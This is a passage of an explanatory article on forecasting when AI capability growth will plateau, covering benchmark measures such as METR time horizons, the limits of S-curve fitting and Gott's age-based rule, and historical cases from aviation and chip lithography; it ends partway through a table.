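# Forecasting when AI capability growth will level off, and whether anyone is qualified to do it

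## What it means for AI progress to level off

Forecasting when AI capability will level off, a branch of technology forecasting, means estimating when AI systems will stop getting markedly better at the tasks people set them, and how far ahead anyone can tell. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, observe that policy debates and large bets on infrastructure depend on the speed of AI progress, and that researchers disagree wildly about how fast it is.

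Few people dispute that such a steep rise in AI capability must end eventually, but they disagree about when it will end and whose forecasts deserve weight. The engineers and scientists who build AI systems are the obvious people to ask, but they can understand how the technology works without knowing when it will stop improving.

Commentators who say that AI has "plateaued" may mean any of three things. They may mean that one method of improving models has stopped working well while others still work. For example, larger training runs (the computation in which a model learns from data) may no longer yield much better models. They may mean a slowdown, in which capability keeps rising but at a clearly lower rate than before. Or they may mean that growth has stopped. In the strict sense, a plateau is a lasting fall in growth to near zero, on a stated measure of capability that has no built-in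 maximum.

A method can stop producing gains without slowing AI progress if a better one replaces it in time, and a slowdown can last for decades without becoming a plateau. Disappointing results from larger training runs are therefore evidence about scaling up training, but they don't by themselves show that AI progress is ending.

### Why test scores always flatten

Most measurements of AI come from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which each model scores between 0 and 100%. Because scores can't exceed 100%, they must eventually flatten even if models keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, treats each benchmark's score as an S-curve, which rises faster and faster, then more and more slowly as it approaches a maximum. A model much too weak for the test scores near zero. When a model's capability roughly matches the test's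 difficulty, its score rises in proportion to capability. Beyond that, the score creeps towards 100%, and the test can no longer be used to distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

Suppose that a model's underlying ability grows by one unit a year and that its benchmark score follows the logistic curve, the standard S-curve, as ability grows. If the score starts at 27%, it will be 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98% in the following years. The yearly gain drops from 23 points to 3, even though ability grows at a constant rate. If ability stopped growing at that stage, the scores would look much the same. Lewis (2026) therefore warns in *General capability* that slowing scores near the top of a benchmark do not prove that AI progress is stalling.

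Researchers use open-ended measures to track progress beyond the maximum score of any one test, and two of these measures dominate the discussion. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a professional software engineer takes to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes.

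To calculate such a figure, METR first collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version that Nguyen and Fithian analysed had 228 tasks. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes an average of the successful times as each task's length. For 29% of the tasks, too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. It then runs the AI system several times on every task, fits a curve relating the system's success rate to task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

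A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people. The AI system usually works several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

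The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale that can still measure progress after models reach the top score on any one of them. The units are arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019. The index has risen in something closer to a straight line over the same period. Lewis points out that the index roughly follows the logarithm of the time horizon, so each doubling of the time horizon adds a similar number of points to the index. Whether growth is levelling off can therefore depend on the measure. If the time horizon stopped doubling and instead gained 100 hours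 every year, growth would be steady in hours, but the index would rise less each year, because going from 100 to 200 hours is a full doubling and going from 1,000 to 1,100 is about a seventh of one. A complete halt would show on both measures, but a forecast of any lesser slowdown is not definite unless the forecaster says which measure it refers to.

Open-ended measures also depend on a supply of harder tasks. In May 2026, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. It added much longer tasks in November. Without them, the chart could have stopped tracking progress while the models kept improving.

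### A long rise made of shorter ones

A technology can keep improving long after the method that first improved it has reached its limit. By the early 1940s, for example, propeller aircraft were nearing their maximum speed because aerodynamics restricts how fast a propeller can usefully spin. According to the magazine Plane & Pilot, engineers understood this and had correctly concluded that jet engines would remove the obstacle. Someone who studied only propellers could have forecast their limit fairly well but badly underestimated how fast aircraft would become.

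Airspeed records show the difficulty with trend extrapolation, which is forecasting by continuing a measured past trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976. They rose by an average of 16 miles per hour (mph) a year until the mid-1950s. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the record by 19 years' worth of progress at the old rate, and from then until 1965 the average was 129 mph a year. The records began rising faster well over a decade after the first jets flew, so even a forecaster who knew that jets were the future would have struggled to predict when they would have this effect.

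A forecaster in 1955 who extended the old rate for ten years would have predicted a gain of 160 mph, but the record rose by more than 1,000 mph. Extending the new rate for fifty years from 1965 would have predicted a further gain of about 6,450 mph, but the last record on the list that AI Impacts consulted in 2019 was from 1976.

Aircraft speeds stopped rising because no successor to the jet was worth paying for. Physics allowed higher speeds, since rockets travel far faster. The blog post *Stalling Progress in Aviation* gives a similar reason for commercial aviation. Airliners could fly faster than their usual 500 to 550 knots, but airlines hold them back to save fuel, and restrictions on sonic booms limit where supersonic aircraft could operate. A blog post about airliners is weak evidence about record-breaking military aircraft. Still, an expert on engines could easily overlook causes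 like cost and demand.

Each method in such a sequence traces its own S-curve, and the long rise is what they add up to. A plateau by a given date therefore requires two things: the present method has run out, and no worthwhile successor has taken over. In terms of probability,

P(plateau) = P(present method runs out) × P(no successor in time, given that it has run out).

If a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that today's methods will stop improving AI within ten years, and a 25% chance that nothing will replace them in time if they do, then the forecaster's probability of a plateau is 20%. Expertise in today's methods helps mostly with the first estimate. The second depends on methods that nobody is an expert in, because they may not exist yet.

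AI methods have already changed several times, and *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) collects forecasts that those changes overturned. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published an influential economics paper on which jobs computers could take over. They assumed that a computer could do only tasks for which a programmer had written rules covering every contingency. Systems that learn from examples soon made that assumption obsolete. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a technology of cheap prediction, which suited the systems of the time but fitted later text and image generators poorly. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do did not include programming, mathematics or question answering.

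Erdil accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI already does with some competence, but objects to it for tasks that AI cannot yet do. The cases support this distinction, but Erdil chose them to illustrate one kind of error, which is failing to foresee a successor technology. They cannot establish that the next successor will arrive, and in the case of aircraft speed it did not.

Even in hindsight, a change of method can be hard to see in the data. The Epoch index sped up around mid-2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis notes that benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where these models do best, also multiplied around then, so part of the acceleration may come from the choice of tests.

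### Growth that needs ever more resources

Progress can also slow with every method still working. A common rule of thumb holds that AI capability rises with the logarithm of the resources that developers spend on it, computing power above all:

C = a + b log R,

where C is capability, R is resources, and a and b are constants. Under this rule each tenfold increase in resources buys the same improvement, and the next one costs ten times as much. If resources multiply by a factor g every year, capability gains b log g a year, which is a straight line. The line stays straight only while resources go on multiplying.

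Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity the world adds for AI each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose the computing power behind new models grows at that rate, and the rate then falls to 1.36-fold. Computing power would still grow by more than a third every year, but its logarithm would grow only a third as fast as before. If capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, an improvement that used to take two years would take six. That would be a slowdown, though many observers would call it a plateau. Capability would stop rising only when computing power did. This rule is rough, since better algorithms also raise what a given amount of computing can do, but it illustrates how a shortage of money or electricity could slow progress for a long time without stopping it.

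### What a checkable forecast must name

Others can score a plateau forecast only if it specifies a measure, a threshold, a date and a probability. "AI will hit a wall soon" can never be proven wrong because it doesn't define the wall or give a date. A forecaster could instead give a 20% probability that the longest time horizon METR reports will grow by less than 10% a year in each of the three years up to the end of 2031. The forecast covers three years because a plateau has to last, which also means that nobody can confirm one until years after it began.

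Forecasts of growth already take this form. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the best time horizon at the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too low. METR's estimate was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is close to Cotra's upper figure. The comparison is approximate because METR had changed its collection of tasks in between. Longer forecasts need even more careful wording, since a one-year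 forecast is already this hard to score.

The lead time of a forecast is how far ahead it looks. From late 2026, lead times of five, ten, twenty and thirty years run to 2031, 2036, 2046 and 2056, and the longer ones are harder to forecast. A time horizon of 40 hours that doubled every seven months, the slower long-run rate, would reach nearly 8 working years after five years, about 2,900 after ten, some 400 million after twenty and about 60 trillion after thirty. No one can time people on tasks that long, so well before 2046 either growth on this measure will have slowed drastically or the measure will have become unusable. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement.

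As of late 2026, neither of the main measures shows a plateau. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, extends the time-horizon chart with longer tasks, and Faisal puts the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch index, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Models do less well on work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of the six models Epoch AI tested on its own office work met the standard it expects of an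 employee.

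## What a trend's shape and age can tell about its end

A forecaster with only a chart of past progress can use the trend's shape or age to estimate when it will end. Growth on an S-curve slows before it stops, so a slowdown may be an early sign of a plateau. And if old trends tend to outlast young ones, a trend's age may indicate how long it has left. Neither method requires knowledge of AI, so if either worked well, an outsider with a good chart could forecast a plateau as reliably as the engineers who build the systems.

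### Why the ceiling barely shows at first

The logistic curve is the solution of the equation

y' = k·y·(1 − y/L),

where y is the quantity that grows, y' is the speed at which it grows, k is its initial growth rate and L is the ceiling, the maximum that the curve approaches. While y is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and y grows exponentially at the rate k. As y approaches L, the term shrinks towards 0 and growth stops. In between comes the inflection point, the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. On a logistic curve this happens when y is exactly half of L.

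The ceiling L affects the curve only through the fraction y/L. When y has reached 1% of the ceiling, it grows 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, and a forecaster would have to measure that 1% difference to estimate L. The growth rate k, however, is visible in the curve's slope from the start.

Suppose a measure of AI capability starts at 1 and at first doubles every seven months, as the time horizon did from 2019. The table compares exponential growth with two logistic curves that start this way but have ceilings of 100 and 1,000.

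| Month | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 35 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 49 | 56 | 114 | 128 |
| 70 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

At month 21 the two logistic curves differ by about 6%, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. Measurements of AI capability are much too imprecise to detect that difference, as METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. The curve with the lower ceiling reaches its inflection point at month 46 and the other at month 70. A forecaster who could not distinguish them at month 21 would not know whether growth would start to slow in two years or in four.

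By month 35 the values are 24 and 31, but even that gap may not be enough to tell the curves apart, because the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a small error in the rate can hide a ceiling. Over the first 21 months, an exponential that doubles every 7.2 months stays within 2% of the curve with a ceiling of 100. Over all 35 months, an exponential that doubles every 7.5 months stays within 8% of it.

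A forecaster who knew the ceiling to within a factor of ten, from a source other than the trend, could date the inflection point to within about two years, or about one year at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. Raising the ceiling tenfold delayed the inflection point by only 23 months, because exponential growth multiplies by ten in little more than three doublings. The estimate holds only if the curve is logistic and its growth rate k stays the same.

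A simulation in the blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* shows that a logistic curve's ceiling is hard to estimate until the data nearly reach it. The simulation takes 16 points from a curve with a ceiling of 1, adds random errors of about 0.05, and uses standard software to estimate the ceiling. When the data stopped at the inflection point, the software failed to produce an estimate. When the data extended to 88% of the ceiling, the estimates in repeated runs ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. The range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18 only when the data extended to 95% of the ceiling. One reader tried 10,000 points from the early part of the curve and could estimate the growth rate to within about 10%, but the height of the curve remained poorly determined.

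### Curves that match until they part

If forecasters knew that AI progress followed a logistic curve, better measurement would eventually let them predict when it will level off, because three perfect measurements would determine the curve's three unknowns. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why even perfect data may not be enough when the forecaster does not know the type of curve.

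They write the equation in a more general form,

y' = k·H(y)·y,

where H is a damping function that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. On a logistic curve H falls in a straight line from the beginning, so the ceiling always has some slight effect. In other processes the brake may come on late. Suppose H stays at 1 until y reaches half of the ceiling and only then begins to fall. Growth is then purely exponential up to that point, whatever the ceiling is. Curves of this kind with the same growth rate and ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until y reaches 0.5, and infinitely many exact measurements below that level could not show which of them a process was following. Statisticians call a model unidentifiable when different settings of it would produce the same data.

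Some of the difficulty remains after the inflection point. Sandberg and colleagues drew curves that coincide up to their inflection points and then approach different ceilings, and others that approach the same ceiling at very different speeds. Forecasters can infer the second half of a curve from the first only if they have some reason to think the two halves are symmetrical.

Late damping can arise naturally. In one simulation, a disease spreads through two groups, one with 10% of the population and the other with the rest, that differ in immunity and incubation period. Two very different combinations of these characteristics produced the same case numbers for about 18 days, after which the numbers diverged sharply. Sales of new products can follow a similar pattern, because early buyers are enthusiasts, who may have little in common with later customers. AI progress would have this structure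 if, for example, the tasks that systems have mastered so far were mainly those whose results a computer can check. Rapid gains on these tasks would then be poor evidence of how far AI will get on work that calls for judgement.

Forecasters who fit a logistic curve to a trend before its inflection point tend to predict the slowdown too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted the curve as new cases came in. The estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real one arrived. Since the ceiling of a logistic curve is twice its value at the inflection point, early estimates of the ceiling tend to be about twice the current level. A forecaster who refits the curve every year may therefore announce every year that growth is about to slow, as forecasters of peak oil production did for decades. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save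 You*, finds the same mistake in forecasts of solar power and in a curve that a team at Wharton fitted to METR's data.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, except when damping is strong at the start, in which case the estimate is more likely to be an upper bound. So a forecaster needs to know something about the cause of the damping even to judge whether the estimate is too low or too high.

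Their main remedy is to use knowledge from outside the data. To illustrate it, they estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points before its inflection point, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1. Their average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. The test makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because they assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centered on the true value, and AI forecasters have no such range to start from.

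*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size of a Zika epidemic in Brazil stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes carry the virus, and in Brazil they become scarce from May. This fact, which curve fitting could not have supplied, suggested that the turning point would come before May 2016. Estimates of the final size improved as the assumed date of the turning point got closer to the real one.

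### A bend can come before more growth

On a real chart, the first visible sign of a plateau would be a bend in the curve. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, studied what a bend is worth as evidence, using a model of an epidemic under lockdown. In the model, people who could catch the disease enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. R₀ is the number of people whom each infected person infects at the beginning. As confinement takes hold, the growth of cases slows, and what happens next depends on the quantity

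R₀ · p/(q + p).

If the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, falls below 1, cases peak and then decline. If it falls but stays above 1, cases return to exponential growth at a lower rate, which continues until the disease begins to run out of people to infect. The curve bends either way, so the bend cannot show which is happening.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's COVID-19 figures up to 29 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after schools closed. It matched those figures well, but its forecasts ranged from a flattening of the epidemic to continued exponential growth, with a 26% chance that the measures in place would bring the disease under control and a 74% chance that they would only slow it.

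Active cases peaked around 18 April. This does not prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 26% chance happen often. Spain had also closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks from 30 March, so the epidemic was under stricter measures than the forecast assumed. Even after the peak, the figures departed from the model's most likely path about two weeks ahead, and the estimate of when cases would drop below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

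*Predictability* (2020), the preprint of the same study, tested the model on complete, error-free data that the model itself had generated, using settings under which the lockdown would fail to stop the disease. Fitted to the growth phase alone, the model still produced widely varying paths and left a 3% chance that the disease was under control, so poor records were not the main cause of the uncertainty. Adding more data sometimes widened the range of forecasts.

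The two outcomes correspond to a plateau and a slowdown. If METR's time horizon began to double every year instead of every few months, a forecaster could not tell from the chart alone whether it would keep doubling every year or stop growing. The comparison is imperfect, because AI progress has no known threshold like R₀ · p/(q + p). But AI developers respond to disappointing results, as governments responded to rising infections, and a forecast that ignores their response can fail for the same reason.

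### How far a defender of S-curves trusts them

Theodore Modis, who founded a forecasting consultancy, has spent decades defending S-curves as forecasting tools. In the essay *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he estimates that he has fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 of them to real data. He and Alain Debecker also fitted some 40,000 to simulated data to measure how far random errors in the data throw off the estimated ceiling. If the data cover about half of the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%, the estimated ceiling should be within 20% of the true one, with 95% confidence.

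The study itself, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), gives slightly different figures: about 35,000 fits, and a 90% confidence level for the same 20% error. Modis repeats the 35,000 figure in *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods. The original figures are probably more reliable, but the difference matters less than what the figures leave out.

In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024), Modis applies the study's tables to three energy series, and the errors shrink as the data cover more of the curve.

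| Series | Share of the fitted curve covered | Error on the ceiling | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from fracking, cumulative | 30% | ±30% | 95% |
| World energy use per year | 70% | ±14% | 90% |
| US oil from older methods, cumulative | 85% | ±2.8% | 95% |

A 30% error on a ceiling would be very good for an AI forecast. But the simulated data came from logistic curves, so the tables account only for measurement error, not for the chance that the process follows one of the other curves Sandberg and colleagues warn about.

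The share of the curve that the data cover is also an estimate, because it depends on the estimated ceiling. If a series has reached 50 and the fitted ceiling is 100, the series seems to be halfway, and the rule of thumb gives an error of 20%. But if the true ceiling is 1,000, the series has covered only 5% of its curve, and the 20% figure doesn't apply. Modis warns that all fitting programs tend to set the ceiling too low. This bias makes the data seem to cover more of the curve than they do, so the forecast looks more precise than it is.

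To compensate, Modis fits each series several times, weighting the data points differently, and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. *Statistical Framework* (2024), a brief report on the distribution of Nobel prizes, puts the forecast at about 235 prizes by the end of 2002 and the actual number at 270, a shortfall of 13%. Modis replied to critics that an error of 18% was within the tables' 95% confidence range. That is a fair defence of the tables, but the totals include every prize Americans had won before the forecast, so the error was much larger as a share of the prizes still to come.

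The forecasts also assume "natural circumstances", by which Modis means the kinds of events that occurred during the period the data cover. If competitors regularly launched strong new products in that period, further launches are part of the trend. A new kind of event can break the trend. US oil production followed its curve closely until about 2008, when it was 80% complete according to the fit, and then fracking sharply increased output. Modis gives fracking its own curve, which is reasonable in hindsight but would not have helped a forecaster in 2007.

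Modis acknowledges a larger failure, in a model that had matched more than a century of data. In the 1970s and 1980s, Cesare Marchetti used S-curves to describe how the world replaces one energy source with another, such as wood with coal and coal with oil. Coal and natural gas began to depart from the model as early as the mid-1960s, and supporters at first expected the deviations to disappear. Modis now calls the original model "unquestionably no longer valid", so its long and excellent fit to the past did not make its forecast reliable.

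Modis's conditions rule out most uses of the method on AI. Modis considers an S-curve appropriate when a well-defined "species" multiplies and competes for a limited resource, or when the data already follow a large part of the curve. AI methods keep changing, and nobody has identified a resource that sets a definite ceiling on the time horizon. The time horizon was also doubling faster than its long-run average by late 2026, so the trend had not begun to bend. Without a bend, a forecaster has no good way to estimate what share of the curve the data cover, and needs that share to look up the error in the tables.

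### Forecasting from age alone

Another approach ignores the trend's shape and uses only its age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Gott reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of the visit, so it had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's existence. If it did, the Wall's remaining life would be between a third of its current age and three times that age, or from 2 years and 8 months to 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years later. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) used the same argument to estimate with 95% confidence that the human species would last between 200,000 and 8 million years in total. Copernicus denied that the Earth has a special place in the universe, and Gott extended the idea to an observer's place in time.

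The rule takes only a few steps to derive. Let T be the total duration of a trend and a its age today. If today is a random moment in the trend's life, the fraction a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend will end within x more years if T is less than a + x, which means that a/T is greater than a/(a + x). The probability of this is

P(end within x years) = 1 − a/(a + x) = x/(a + x).

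When x equals a, the probability is one half. The median remaining duration of a trend is therefore its present age.

Alexander applies this rule to AI for people who distrust detailed models of its progress. If the current era began in 2019, the trend is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within another two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, which matches the figure in the essay. Alexander also writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. This is a slip, because seven years is the median, and the rule gives extremely long durations enough probability to make the mean infinite.

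The distinction affects the result. Alexander's justification is the Lindy effect, which *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) describes as a tendency for a technology's remaining life expectancy to grow in proportion to its age. Such a tendency appears when the chance of lasting at least T years falls as a power of T, say as 1/T^b. The chance that something of age a will last x more years is then

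P(last x more years) = (a/(a + x))^b.

Gott's rule is the case where b = 1. For a seven-year-old trend to last seven more years on average, b would have to be 2, and the chance that it ends within two years would be 40% instead of 22%. The Lindy effect alone does not determine b, so a forecaster would have to estimate it from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. The forecast would then no longer depend on age alone.

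### The start date decides the answer

To use the rule, a forecaster also has to decide when the trend began. Alexander's date of 2019 is roughly when language models began growing rapidly in size. If the trend began in 2012, when a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest set off the deep learning boom, it is 14 years old. If it began in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and the Epoch index began rising faster, it is about two years old. The table gives the chance that the trend will continue for each lead time.

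| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, reasoning models | 2 | 29% | 17% | 9% | 6% |
| 2019, scaling of language models | 7 | 58% | 41% | 26% | 19% |
| 2012, deep learning | 14 | 74% | 58% | 41% | 32% |

At ten years the answers range from 17% to 58% depending on the start date, and the rule gives no basis for choosing one. Someone who expects AI to stall can therefore justify a recent date, and someone who expects growth can justify an early one.

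The start date also determines what "the end" means. Alexander describes the rule as predicting the time until a trend next changes shape, based on the time since its last change. Measured that way, the trend's age would be about two years instead of seven, because the pace accelerated around mid-2024. But the next change could be another acceleration, so a 50% chance that the current pace will change within two years is compatible with almost any chance of a plateau.

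If we instead count the trend's age from 2012, we ignore several changes of method and pace since then and ask when improvement of any kind will stop, which is closer to the question of a plateau. The resulting probabilities are for continued improvement at any speed, including growth far slower than today's.

### What the Broadway test showed

Gott tested the rule on New York theatre. According to *How to Predict Everything*, on 27 May 1993 Gott looked up the 44 plays and musicals listed in the New Yorker, called the theatres to ask when each had opened, and calculated a 95% interval for when each would close. At the time of that account, 36 had closed, all within their intervals. According to an article quoted in the 2017 forum thread *Please remember to return your library books before then*, 42 had closed by 2016 and two were still running.

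The intervals ran from 1/39 of a show's age to 39 times its age. This is so wide that a show that had been open for a year could close any time between nine days and 39 years later and the prediction would still count as a success. Intervals that held exactly 95% of the time would miss about two shows in 42, so missing none is a good result but not a surprising one. For a seven-year-old AI trend, the same interval runs from about two months to 273 years.

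The physicist Carlton Caves raises another problem besides width. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he argues that the rule can work across a whole group of cases and still fail for any one of them. He considers a group in which every case has the same known duration. Suppose every show in New York ran for exactly one year. On a random day, the ages of the current shows would be spread evenly between 0 and 12 months, and half of the shows would have more time ahead of them than behind them, as Gott's rule requires. But a show that had been running for 11 months would have one month left, while the rule would give it a 50% chance of at least 11 more.

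The random timing of the observation guarantees the result for the group, however long shows typically run. But once the forecaster knows a particular show's age, its chance of continuing depends on how long such shows usually run. Success with 44 shows therefore does not establish that the rule works for a single case whose age is known, and a forecast about AI concerns a single case.

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) applies Gott's rule to a woman on her 50th birthday and gets a 50% chance that she lives past 100 and a one in three chance that she lives past 150. The paper also considers an excited atom that decays after 20 minutes on average, and whose chance of decaying in the next minute is the same however long it has already lasted. After 15 minutes, its chance of lasting at least another hour is about 5%, but the rule makes it 20%. Caves offered a $6,000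 bet on the lifespans of a group of dogs. Physics World reported that Gott replied, "I don't do bets," and considered this one biased against the theory.

In reply to earlier criticism, Gott accepted that the rule does not apply to an atom whose decay rate is known, and defended it for cases where nobody knows the relevant timescale. In a later paper, Caves came fairly close to Gott's position. He rejected Gott's two main derivations without calling the rule itself wrong, and said that forecasters should use it only when the thing in question has no identifiable timescales. They still disagree about how often people are that ignorant. Gott applied the rule to the Soviet Union, Microsoft and the Chicago White Sox, among others.

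Even a little knowledge can change a forecast. In 1996 the White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them about a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Caves calculates that assuming they had the same chance as every other major-league team would have raised this to 26%. They won in 2005. One win is little evidence of which probability was better, but the second calculation used relevant information that the rule left out.

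### When age is useful evidence

The rule does hold under some conditions. According to *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Ord (2023) finds that the Lindy effect arises from many different mechanisms and can be a useful guide when people know little about lifespans.

One such mechanism is a constant but unknown risk. Suppose a trend faces the same risk of ending every year, and before observing it a forecaster considers every level of risk equally likely. The trend's age is then useful evidence, because each year it survives makes a high risk less plausible. After *a* years, the chance that it will last *x* more is exactly *a*/(*a* + *x*), which is Gott's rule.

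This version makes it easier to see the rule's weak point, which is the assumption that the risk is constant. That is unlikely to be true of AI progress if it depends on ever larger amounts of computing power, since each further year then costs much more than the one before. When the risk rises with age, as it does for people, the rule overestimates the chance of survival. It could also underestimate that chance if AI systems became able to find new methods faster than old ones ran out. A forecaster can judge between these possibilities only by studying how AI progress works.

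Alexander argues that anyone who confidently predicts an early end to AI progress should either present a model of it or accept the Lindy effect as the default. That is reasonable to ask of someone who is nearly certain that progress will stop within two years, since the default puts the chance at 22%. But partial knowledge can justify a different number, as it does with the White Sox. The same demand applies equally to people who expect progress to continue for decades.

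Even simple arithmetic can override the rule at long lead times. The rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 26% chance of continuing for another twenty years, but if METR's time horizon kept doubling for that long, it would reach tasks far too long for anyone to time.

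## Past technologies whose limits were predicted too early or missed

Engineers can sometimes work out a technology's ceiling from physics, without waiting for its growth to slow. Such an estimate would be very useful to a forecaster, because on a logistic curve even a rough ceiling is enough to date the inflection point. Experts have made many such estimates, and some were far too pessimistic or far too optimistic. One of the best-documented failures concerns the machines that print computer chips.

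### The narrowest line that light could print

Chip makers print circuits by optical lithography. They coat a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with a light-sensitive chemical called resist and project the image of a circuit onto it through a lens. They then strip away the resist that the light struck and use the remaining pattern to build the circuit. Narrower lines allow smaller circuits, which run faster and cooler. In the late 1960s, lithography machines printed lines 10 to 15 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) wide.

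From 1977 onwards, experts confidently predicted that the method would soon reach its limit. Rebecca Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed their reasoning from trade journals, company records and interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry. The experts started from the Rayleigh criterion, a formula from optics:

R = k₁ · λ/NA.

R is the width of the narrowest line a machine can print, λ is the wavelength of light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of the size of the lens. The constant k₁ depends on the quality of the lens, the resist and the manufacturing process.

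The machines of the late 1970s used light with a wavelength of 0.436 µm and lenses with an aperture of 0.167. With k₁ at about 1.0, they could print lines about 2.6 µm wide. Experts thought it would be difficult to use wavelengths shorter than about 0.24 µm, so they put the limit at

R = 1.0 × 0.24/0.167 = 1.44 µm.

(Henderson calls the 0.24 µm light in the calculation the "i-line", but engineers use that name for 0.365 µm light.) X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths, and the industry expected one or the other to replace optical lithography. IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography.

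According to the formula, a bigger lens would also print narrower lines. Experts ruled this out because a bigger lens has a smaller depth of focus, which is the distance above and below the wafer within which the image stays sharp:

D = k₂ · λ/NA², with k₂ = 0.5.

Doubling the aperture halves the line width but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. In the early 1980s chip makers needed a depth of focus about three times the line width, because with a smaller margin they could not reliably keep the wafer in focus. As a formula, the requirement was

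0.5 · λ/NA² ≥ 3 · k₁ · λ/NA.

The wavelength cancels out, and with k₁ at 1.0 the aperture can be at most 0.5/3, or about 0.167. Chip makers already had lenses with that aperture, so shorter wavelengths seemed to be the only practical way to print narrower lines, and they could narrow the lines only to 1.44 µm.

### How the limit moved

The lenses improved first. The leading machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, and engineers found it very hard to raise their aperture above 0.167. From 1978 manufacturers introduced machines with glass lenses, which could have larger apertures. Nikon and Canon entered the industry in the early 1980s and made a series of breakthroughs in lens-making, which experts had considered a mature science with little left to gain. These breakthroughs took years to reach their Western rivals.

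Bigger lenses were useful only if chip makers could cope with a smaller depth of focus. They put increasing effort into this, until the leading manufacturers needed a depth of focus only about equal to the line width. Changing the 3 in the requirement above to a 1 raises the largest usable aperture from 0.167 to 0.50. Better resists and tighter process control also lowered k₁, to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 in research. The table applies the Rayleigh formula to Henderson's figures, with the wavelength fixed at 0.24 µm.

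| Assumptions | Aperture | k₁ | Narrowest line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' calculation, late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 µm |
| Larger glass lenses | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.56 µm |
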